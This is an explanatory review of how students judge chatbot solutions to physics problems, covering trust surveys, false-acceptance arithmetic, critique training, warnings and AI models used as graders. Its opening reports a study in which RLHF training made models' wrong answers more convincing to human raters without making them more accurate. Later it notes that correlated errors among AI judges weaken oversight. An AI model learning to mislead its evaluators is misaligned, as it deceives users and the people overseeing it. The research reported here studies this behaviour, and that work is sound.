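Developers also depend on human judgement. They commonly train a chatbot by having people rate its answers, then adjusting the model to produce more of what the raters approve of. This rewards only correct answers if raters can always tell right from wrong, but otherwise it also rewards wrong answers that they mistake for right ones. The average reward for wrong answers is then the raters' false acceptance rate, and training pushes the model towards the kinds of wrong answer that raters are most likely to accept.

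Wen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training). They gave people a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers, from before and after the training. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems.

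Those models were small and are now old, the tasks were not physics, and the people were short of time. When a problem has a known answer, developers can reward a model only for a correct final answer instead of relying on raters, and they have trained many reasoning models this way. This removes the incentive to make a wrong answer look right, but it does not directly improve the accompanying explanation, which can be as poor as o3's was for the Georgia Tech circuit.

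## Surveys of trust, and the cost of not checking

Students who can't easily check a chatbot's solution have to decide how far to trust it. Surveys show what students believe about chatbots but are a poor guide to how well students check the solutions.

### What students say

For *Skepticism vs. Convenience*, researchers at Virginia Tech surveyed first-year physics majors before and after two class sessions on language models. The table shows how many students agreed with four statements about chatbots.

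| Statement | Before (52 students) | After (about 40) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy | 79% | 82% |
| They can accurately check my work | 54% | 48% |
| They solve problems better than the average physics student | 54% | 32% |
| Their help can leave me with false confidence | 58% | 88% |

The changes in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are unlikely to be (p = 0.002 for each). The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match individual answers, and fewer students took the second one. Dropouts alone can't explain the change in the last row, though, because about 30 students agreed before the lesson and 35 after it.

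The third row gives a reason to doubt that more scepticism is always better. The instructors had told the class that chatbots are accurate on introductory physics, and most benchmark results suggest that current models beat the average student. After learning that the models work with probabilities, one student wrote, "I don't trust AI as much at all anymore". The lesson may have made some students both more wary of chatbots and less accurate in judging them.

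An exercise in the lesson probably contributed to the rise in the last row. Students used a chatbot to learn how to calculate the pitch that an observer hears when moving towards a sound source. Nearly all got the right answer, and most rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10. They then tried a problem in which the source moved instead, using their notes but no chatbot. Most got it wrong, and many of those who did were confident in their answers.

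A moving observer and a moving source need different formulas. At a tenth of the speed of sound, an observer approaching a 500 Hz source hears 550 Hz, but if the source approaches the observer, the observer hears 556 Hz. A student who reused the first formula would be off by only 1%, too little to notice from the size of the answer. Since the chatbots had mostly been right about the first problem, checking their solutions would not have prevented the false confidence.

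Before the lesson, half of the Virginia Tech students said they used chatbots at least weekly to get solutions, and 53% said they did so more often than they thought best for learning. For *Scaffold or Crutch?* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues asked 40 American undergraduates in science, engineering and mathematics what they would type into a chatbot for help with a physics problem about a lift. Of the 37 whose answers the researchers classified, 20 (54%) would have asked it to solve the problem directly. The other 17 would have asked narrower questions, such as how much acceleration a passenger can comfortably stand.

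In the same survey, 33 of the 40 students thought chatbots would help explain the relevant physics, but 28 were unsure or negative about using them to verify a solution. The Virginia Tech students seem more trusting on that point, but they answered a different question, so the two surveys don't show that trust has grown.

In *Students' perceptions of using ChatGPT in a physics class* (2023), Ding, Li and colleagues compared students' trust in ChatGPT's answers with the accuracy of those answers. To regain lost exam marks, 40 students put the questions they had got wrong to ChatGPT and said whether they agreed with its answers. Of its 362 answers, 307 were right. Students agreed with 295 of the right answers and 30 of the 55 wrong ones, although they already had the answer key and the assignment warned them that ChatGPT made mistakes.

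Nineteen of the 40 students agreed with every answer. Judging by the averages that Ding and colleagues give for each group, these 19 accepted most of the 30 wrong answers that the class accepted, so the other students must have caught most of the errors they saw. The class's false acceptance rate of 55% therefore averages students who accepted everything with students who checked fairly well.

ChatGPT also changed its answer 41 times when students questioned it further. It changed 11% of its right answers (34) and 13% of its wrong ones (seven), so a change was almost no evidence that the first answer had been wrong.

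### What self-reports leave out

In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of 313 university students said they verified AI output, but only 74.4% said they had become better at judging its accuracy. Verifying can mean many things. For example, one student who had come across invented references now asks the chatbot for a link to each paper and checks it. This works well for references, but a homework solution has no equivalent link to check.

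Students can also sincerely describe themselves as cautious but not always act that way. Several of the sceptical students in *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* still handed in AI-generated code or models they did not understand.

Asking people how sure they are about a particular answer doesn't solve the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent that wrote and edited the code. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the finished program 4 or 5 out of 5.

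Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. People who fixed one hidden defect and missed another rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not reliably spend longer or run the code more often than others. A survey that asks each student only once how carefully they check relies on comparing different people, and the ratings were not informative for that.

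### How many accepted answers are wrong

The share of wrong answers among those a student accepts depends on the model as well as the student. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *f* the false acceptance rate and *t* the share of right answers that the student accepts. Of all the model's answers, a fraction (1 − a)f is wrong but accepted, and a fraction at is right and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

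(1 − a)f / [(1 − a)f + at].

In Ding and colleagues' class, 30 of the 325 answers that students accepted (9%) were wrong. If every student had accepted every answer, 15% would have been wrong.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate and solves 1,000 problems, 100 of them wrongly. A student who checks nothing accepts all 1,000 answers, so 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. At the rates in Krupp and colleagues' German study (f = 0.57, t = 0.91), a student would accept 57 wrong answers and 819 right ones, so 6.5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. At the rates Deutsch and Oca found at Duke (f = 0.079, t = 0.789), a student would accept about eight wrong answers and 710 right ones, so only 1.1% of the accepted answers would be wrong. But that student would also reject 282 answers, about two-thirds of them right.

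| | 90% accurate model | 98% accurate model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted answers that are wrong, no checking | 10% | 2% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong, German rates | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong, Duke rates | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Rejected answers that are right, German rates | 65% | 91% |
| Rejected answers that are right, Duke rates | 67% | 92% |

A student who switched from the 90% model to the 98% model and stopped checking would accept wrong answers less often than one who kept the 90% model and checked at the German rates. At the Duke rates, the student who kept the 90% model and checked would accept them less often.

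These numbers are only illustrations, because they combine accuracy on one set of problems with acceptance rates from other sets. The problems in the German study were also much harder than those at Duke. The false acceptance rate may also rise as the remaining errors become subtler. If students accepted wrong answers as readily as right ones, checking would not lower the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

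The uncertainty over neutral ratings in the German study matters less here, because the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends only on the model's accuracy and the ratio f/t. If students gave neutral ratings about equally often to right and wrong answers, counting those ratings as rejections would hardly change the 6.5%.

### The case for checking less

If a chatbot were right 98% of the time and a student judged its answers at the Duke rates, the student would catch 18 of the 20 errors in 1,000 problems but also reject 207 right answers, about 11 for every error caught. If each check took three minutes, the student would spend nearly three hours per error caught, not counting the time lost to false alarms.

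Research on automation offers some support for checking less. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people weigh the expected value of information against the effort of getting it. On that view, checking a reliable source less often can be sensible. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an automated aid may do more harm than good if its reliability falls below about 70–75%, but people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. Current chatbots are well above that threshold on standard problems presented as text.

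In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025), Kortemeyer compares many end-of-chapter problems to working out √54,031 by hand, which students already considered pointless a decade ago. He tested GPT-5 Thinking on two of his old final exams, and it got 27 and 25 of the 30 questions right. Most of its mistakes were in reading circuit diagrams and on questions that required drawing light rays with a ruler. The comparison with square roots isn't exact, because calculators almost never get one wrong and anyone can check the result by squaring it.

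Checking can also make a right answer look wrong. In another of Kortemeyer's problems, a 60 kg woman stands on a scale in an accelerating lift. The lift, scale and woman have a total mass of 875 kg, and the tension in the cable is 9,410 N. The scale reads 60/875 of the tension, or 645 N. If the lift were on the Moon and the tension stayed the same, the scale would still read 645 N, because the weaker gravity would let the lift accelerate faster. GPT-5 Thinking got this right. A student who expected a lower reading on the Moon and checked the answer against that expectation would reject a correct solution.

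The case for checking less is much weaker for problems with diagrams. On textbook problems with images, o4-mini was right 79% of the time. With that accuracy and the Duke rates, three-minute checks would catch one error for every 16 minutes of checking, compared with one for every nearly three hours with the 98% model. Students who want to save time could stop checking routine text problems but still check what the chatbot read from a picture.

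### What happens when errors are rare

The opposing argument is that people who rarely meet errors look for them less carefully. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people search images for a target. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets when targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners. A chatbot that is 90% accurate errs about as often as targets appear in some of these experiments.

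People may miss rare targets because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which targets appeared in 10% and 50% of trials. People may also become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), examines such shifts in the threshold for reporting.

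The signal detection model used earlier for the Duke results shows how large a reasonable shift could be. A student who is as skilled as the Duke students, knows how accurate the chatbot is, and sets a threshold to get as many verdicts right as possible would accept 13% of the wrong solutions if half of all solutions were wrong. The same student would accept about 45% of the wrong solutions from a 90% accurate chatbot and about 74% from a 98% accurate one. When errors are rare, most moderate suspicions are false alarms, so ignoring them produces more correct verdicts overall.

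If students adjusted their thresholds in this way, 4.9% of the answers they accepted from the 90% model would be wrong, and 1.5% of those from the 98% model, compared with 1.1% and 0.2% in the table. A student who cared more about missed errors would be stricter. For example, if missing an error were ten times as bad as rejecting a right answer, a student using the best threshold for the 98% model would miss about 35% of the errors.

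People who monitor reliable machines also tend to check them too little, which researchers call complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency occurs in both experts and novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment in the paper, people noticed more failures when a system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

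Some of this research concerns machines far more reliable than chatbots. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses operators whose systems fail once in ten million hours. A student who does ten problems a week with a 98% accurate chatbot will get a wrong answer about every five weeks. Nobody knows whether that is often enough to keep the student alert, especially if the student doesn't notice the errors.

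In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study, participants' alertness may have faded quickly after they saw the agent's code fail a test. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. However, those 11 cases came from just six people. Participants also fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure, and fading alertness should bring the rate back towards that level, not far below it. Chance or harder tasks therefore probably explain part of the drop.

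Little direct evidence shows that using chatbots erodes the habit of checking. In the same study, people with more experience of AI agents fixed about as many hidden defects as those with less. Knowledge of Python helped considerably, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Many physics students may also have had little habit of checking to begin with, since in the exams described earlier only 20 of 329 wrote checks without being asked.

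### Checking as practice

The argument about learning is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how often chatbots make mistakes. A student who accepts 1,000 solutions from a 98% accurate model without checking any will have about 980 right answers, but no practice in telling which ones are right. The student will still need that skill in an exam without a chatbot, or when a lab measurement disagrees with a calculation.

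In *When AI gets an A* (2026), Babayeva, Widenhorn and Kortemeyer argue that physics courses should teach "how we decide what to trust", how to justify claims, and how to connect models to evidence. They think these skills are worth learning even when answers are easy to get. This doesn't require students to check every chatbot solution, but it means that three minutes spent estimating an answer or testing a limiting case can be useful study even if the chatbot turns out to be right.

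Students under pressure may not see it that way. At Virginia Tech, 65% of students agreed before the lesson that deadlines would be a likely reason for them to use a chatbot, and 88% agreed afterwards. Kortemeyer proposes giving marks for the process, including modelling assumptions, unit analysis, limiting cases and estimates. Students would then have a reason to check their work even if the chatbot rarely made mistakes.

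## Trials of help: training, chatbot design and AI checkers

Giving marks for checking may make students check more often, but it won't by itself make them better at it. Researchers have tried to improve students' judgement by training them to critique solutions, changing how chatbots present answers, and having a second AI check the first one's work.

### Practice at critiquing

The second half of Borse and colleagues' study compared two ways of preparing students to judge an AI solution. It involved 24 laboratory groups of three students in a first-semester physics course for future engineers. Fifteen groups spent about half an hour solving a problem about a sphere rolling down a slope and sketching its height over time. The other nine read an AI solution to the same problem and answered 15 questions about it. All the groups then judged o4-mini's solution to the version of the spinning-bowl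 problem that included a diagram. The model had skipped the numerical integration in that solution.

The 15 questions followed the Minnesota Assessment of Problem Solving (MAPS), the rubric the physicists had used to score o4-mini. Each of the rubric's five categories had three questions. The table applies the categories to the wrong solution for the rolling sphere.

| MAPS category | What a marker looks for | The wrong sphere solution |
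| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful description | Known and wanted quantities, with a diagram where one helps | Thin, with no diagram |
| Physics approach | Suitable principles | Good: conservation of energy |
| Specific application | Principles applied correctly to this situation | Faulty: no spin energy |
| Mathematical procedures | Valid algebra, calculation and graphs | Good |
| Logical progression | Steps that connect and lead to the answer | Good |

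A student who works through the categories has to consider whether the energy equation is right for a rolling sphere. This directs attention to the line with the error but doesn't supply the missing term.

Many of the groups that had only solved a problem gave the AI solution high scores because it looked polished. They were often confident in this solution but cautious about AI in general. Several other groups objected to it because of their own misconceptions, and some made good points about missing diagrams or skipped steps. Like the experts, several of the groups that had practised critiquing noticed that the solution gave only a qualitative plot where the problem called for numerical integration. Some also noticed that it never clearly defined its symbol for the rolling angle.

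Most of the problem-solving groups had correctly derived the equation for the sphere on the slope, so they knew some of the relevant physics. Solving a related problem evidently doesn't help learners as much as having their own answer to the problem itself.

Borse and colleagues' comparison is exploratory. They report patterns rather than counts, and they assigned whole laboratory sections to each kind of preparation. The critique groups had also practised with the categories that they and the experts used in the final task, so their comments could have become more like the experts' without the groups getting better at finding physics errors. The only solution in the final task was flawed, so students who had just become more suspicious could also have appeared to improve.

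Sadidi and Prestel studied 39 trainee physics teachers in *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content*. The trainees' average rating of ChatGPT's answers fell from 3.16 to 2.66 after they examined the answers against four criteria. The study had no control group, and the lower rating shows only that the trainees thought less of the answers.

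Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) used both good and bad answers in a school study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. They gave 76 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, these pupils and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came on paper with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

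| | Workshop | No workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the suggested prompt when it was complete | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Used the suggested prompt when it left things out | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop pupils' verdicts on the chatbot's answers also matched the quality of the prompts more closely, and their final scores were modestly higher. This suggests that the workshop did more than make pupils generally suspicious, although its effect on prompt use did not differ reliably between complete and incomplete prompts. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, and they excluded 27 workshop pupils who missed the test session. If those pupils were less diligent, excluding them would have made the workshop look more effective than it was. The study also can't show whether the effect lasts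 longer than two days.

Students may not learn more from evaluating AI solutions than from solving homework problems themselves. In *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026), algorithms students who evaluated AI solutions did no better in exams than those who solved the problems, even on exam questions modelled on the homework. The researchers suspect the benefit depends on how carefully the task guides students, which fits the research on erroneous examples.

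### Shorter answers and warnings

Training takes class time and its effects may fade, whereas a change to the chatbot reaches everyone who uses it. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* describes how Li and colleagues tested two such changes. One chatbot gave shorter answers, and another expressed uncertainty in every answer. This quasi-experiment followed the one in which learners reported only about 15% of errors.

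Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy. This is some of the more direct evidence that long explanations make checking harder. But learners who got shorter answers did not turn to other sources more often. A reader can find a logical fallacy by comparing parts of an answer, but has to look elsewhere to learn that a plausible formula is wrong. A shorter solution to the rolling sphere problem, for example, would still leave out the spin energy.

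Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make expressions of uncertainty more credible and keep learners engaged when they stop relying on the chatbot.

A warning on every answer can't tell a student which answers are wrong. By Bayes' rule, a warning changes the odds that an answer is wrong as follows:

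odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if wrong) / P(warning if right).

If every answer carries the warning, its probability is 1 for both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't change the odds that an answer is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. With a warning on every answer, 10% of the answers with warnings are wrong, which is just the chatbot's overall error rate. If it instead warns about 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones carry warnings. Then 40% of the answers with warnings are wrong, compared with under 5% of the rest, and a student could spend their checking time on 150 answers instead of 1,000.

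A constant warning can make students more cautious about every answer, so they accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. That could explain the mixed effects on learning.

Caution doesn't always lead students to check independently, either. In a classroom experiment at Saarland University, 252 school students used one of two versions of an AI-supported learning system, which differed only in whether a message warned of possible errors. Students who saw the warning asked the same system for significantly more hints, perhaps for reassurance.

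Telling learners the model's confidence in each answer is more promising. Research at UC Irvine (2025) found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, but that explanations can help them tell right answers from wrong ones if the wording conveys the model's confidence. However, a model can have high confidence in a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in all 100 attempts at two mechanics questions, so a warning based on how much its answers varied would have missed both errors.

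Designers can also try to correct errors before students see them. In *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* (2026), a structured dialogue led models to correct all 17 of their errors in reading images. With only 17 cases, the true correction rate could be as low as about 82%. The result also doesn't show how often the same dialogue would lead a model to change a right answer. This matters because students in Ding and colleagues' study got ChatGPT to change 11% of its right answers by questioning it. The researchers have yet to test the method with students.

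*Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes a tutor with a mode in which the student gives instructions in words and the AI deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes for the student to find. This could keep students alert when natural errors are rare, but a student who misses a planted mistake might learn it as correct.

### A second AI as checker

Students can also ask another chatbot whether a chatbot's solution is right. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested how well models mark physics answers in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks. The models marked each answer without a solution, with the official solution, and with a false one. The marking error in the table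 is the average gap between the mean of the five models' marks and the human mark, as a share of the marks available.

| | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marking error | 12.7% | 8.3% | 31.6% |
| Full marks from all five models, zero from humans | 13 answers | 2 answers | not reported |
| Zero from all five models, full marks from humans | 9 answers | 12 answers | 5 answers worth several marks |

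Judging from the average marks, roughly a third of the 1,151 answers must have scored zero, so the thirteen that fooled all five models were perhaps only 3% or 4% of the completely wrong answers. But the models clearly tended to accept the same wrong answers. If each had independently accepted a quarter of them, all five would have accepted only about one wrong answer in a thousand.

With the official solution, the 13 cases fell to two because the models had a number to compare with the answer. One of those two may be due to an error in the answer key. In the usual textbook version of the question, someone pounds a 2 cm cork into a full wine jug with a force of 120 N, and the student must find the extra force on the jug's base, which is 14 cm across. The base has 49 times the area of the cork, so the force is 5,880 N. GPT-3.5 got about 5,882 N, and all five models accepted it. The official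 answer is 5,760 N, apparently because it subtracts the original 120 N.

The solution did not help with false rejections. One question was how much longer a 100 m football pitch is than a 100-yard field. GPT-3.5 answered 9.361 yards and the official answer was 9.4, but all five models gave GPT-3.5's answer zero. A student who trusted such a checker would reject a correct answer because of rounding.

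A false solution harmed the marking far more. Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek make the official answers wrong, for instance by changing a sign or multiplying by ten. The models then often marked correct answers down for not matching. This was partly because their instructions were to mark strictly against the supplied solution, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't have recognised the right physics. But a student could get the same result by giving an AI checker another chatbot's wrong solution as the model answer and asking it to mark their own work.

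Checking was less accurate on longer problems. On 771 questions from Durham University physics exams, with no solution supplied, the models' marks differed from the human marks by 20–25% of the available marks. Different people had marked these answers, which may explain some of the difference. The models also had to give a mark without writing out any reasoning. In a pilot, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason first reduced its errors. A current reasoning model would probably do better.

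Donaldson and colleagues found that older models marked most leniently in the areas of physics they were worst at. On one electromagnetism question, GPT-4o gave its own solutions 89 percentage points more than the human markers did, even with the mark scheme. Newer models came much closer to the human marks, with Gemini 3 Pro off by an average of 7.6 percentage points, but GPT-5.1 still rarely gave a mark near zero.

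Models that were better at solving text problems also tended to mark imperfect handwritten solutions more accurately (the correlation between solving accuracy and marking error was −0.68). The comparison covers only a handful of models, but it suggests that they, like students, use the same knowledge to check solutions as to solve problems.

### When the checker shares the error

One of the 13 wrong answers concerned the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool measuring 28 m by 8.5 m and 1.8 m deep. GPT-3.5 counted only the weight of the water and got 4.2 million N. The official answer, 28 million N, includes the air pressing down on the water. All five models accepted GPT-3.5's answer. The arithmetic is right, and the mistake, if it is one, was to leave out the air. A model that also leaves out the air will confirm the answer however carefully it checks the calculation.

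Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a second model, used as a checker, approves 95% of its right solutions. If the checker approves only 20% of the wrong ones, 2.3% of the approved solutions will be wrong. If it often makes the same mistakes as the chatbot and approves 70% of the wrong ones, 7.6% of the approved solutions will be wrong, which is not much better than the 10% without a checker.

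Asking more models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges (models that grade other models' output) and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A standard formula turns the correlation r into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

However many judges one adds, the result never exceeds 1/r, or about 4.8.

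Choosing a more capable checker, or one from a different company, doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer and when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of judges from different vendors still tended to be wrong in the same places. These studies concern general benchmarks and grading tasks, so the correlations may be higher or lower in physics.

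A second model provides a more independent check when it works from different information or uses a different method. A student can leave out the first solution, so that the second model doesn't reuse its assumptions, and describe the diagram in words, so that the second model doesn't misread it in the same way. For the spinning bowl problem, a program that calculates the motion in small steps would test an algebraic solution, but only if the program's equations don't come from that solution.

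Contradictions also reveal errors, even when nobody has the right answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a model that asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. But a consistent model can still be wrong, as the drone question showed.

### People working with an AI critic

An AI checker can be useful even if its verdicts are unreliable, because it can point to a suspicious line and leave the student to decide. The best test of this is a data science study, *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026) showed 97 students on a graduate-level course a faulty program beside a correct one, and asked them to write a hint that would help someone fix the faulty one. They randomly assigned the students to three conditions.

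| Help from GPT-4 | Hints that identified no mistake |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45% |
| A hint available at any time | 25% |
| A hint shown after the student had written one, followed by revision | 12.5% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically reliable. Students who wrote their own hint first spent more than twice as long on the first of two such tasks, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. They scored no better than the other students on a later debugging test. The AI's redundant and inaccurate remarks also appeared in students' hints, even when students had written their own first.

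The students knew that the program was wrong and had a correct one to compare it with. A student with a chatbot's physics solution has neither advantage. The result supports making one's own attempt before asking for criticism, but it doesn't show that a critic would make anyone doubt a convincing solution.

Even experts can have trouble checking an AI system's judgements. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors of four points but only 29% of those of two points. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had recognised a problem.

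A detailed critique can also narrow people's judgement. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four raters, the closer agreement could be chance, but it would also fit the critique having anchored them. Similarly, an AI checker that lists six small notation errors in a physics solution could draw attention away from a missing force.

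AI critics seem most useful when they examine something the human has not. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and several praised the AI for finding discrepancies in the papers' code. One wrote that the AI did better than the human reviewers only at checking the code. By contrast, *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for feedback and evaluation in experimental physics* (2025) found that ChatGPT gave consistent feedback on the organisation and clarity of laboratory reports but was less reliable on technical reasoning and interpreting data.

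The interface can also help people spot problems. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual tool for researchers and practitioners who evaluate AI-generated explanations in bulk. In a controlled study, participants found more problematic explanations with it than with a simpler tool. But they were comparing many explanations at once, and a student usually has only one.

### Evidence and prior knowledge

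The kinds of help differ in how well researchers have tested them and in how much a learner needs to know to use them.

| Help | Evidence | What the learner must already know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice at critiquing | Weak to moderate: small comparisons of whole classes or laboratory sections | Enough physics to answer the questions that a rubric raises |
| Shorter answers | Weak to moderate: one quasi-experiment | Enough to follow the argument and spot a contradiction |
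| A warning on every answer | Moderate for greater caution, weak for learning | Enough to decide which answers to doubt |
| A second AI's verdict | Strong that an official solution helps it, weak for benefit to students | Little if the verdict is right, but enough to solve the problem if the two AIs disagree |
| A second AI's criticism | Moderate: one randomised trial, in data science | Enough to judge each criticism |

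A novice has the least to do when a second AI agrees with the chatbot, but an error that both models make then goes unnoticed. Giving the checker an official solution makes it more accurate, but a student who has that solution can compare the final answers without an AI.

None of these trials gave physics students a mix of right and wrong solutions and measured how often they accepted wrong ones and rejected right ones, both with and without help. Such a trial would not be hard to run, but it would need more students than the Purdue experiment, which had 72 in total. If each student judged one wrong solution, researchers would need about 135 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 57% to 40% in the share of wrong solutions accepted.
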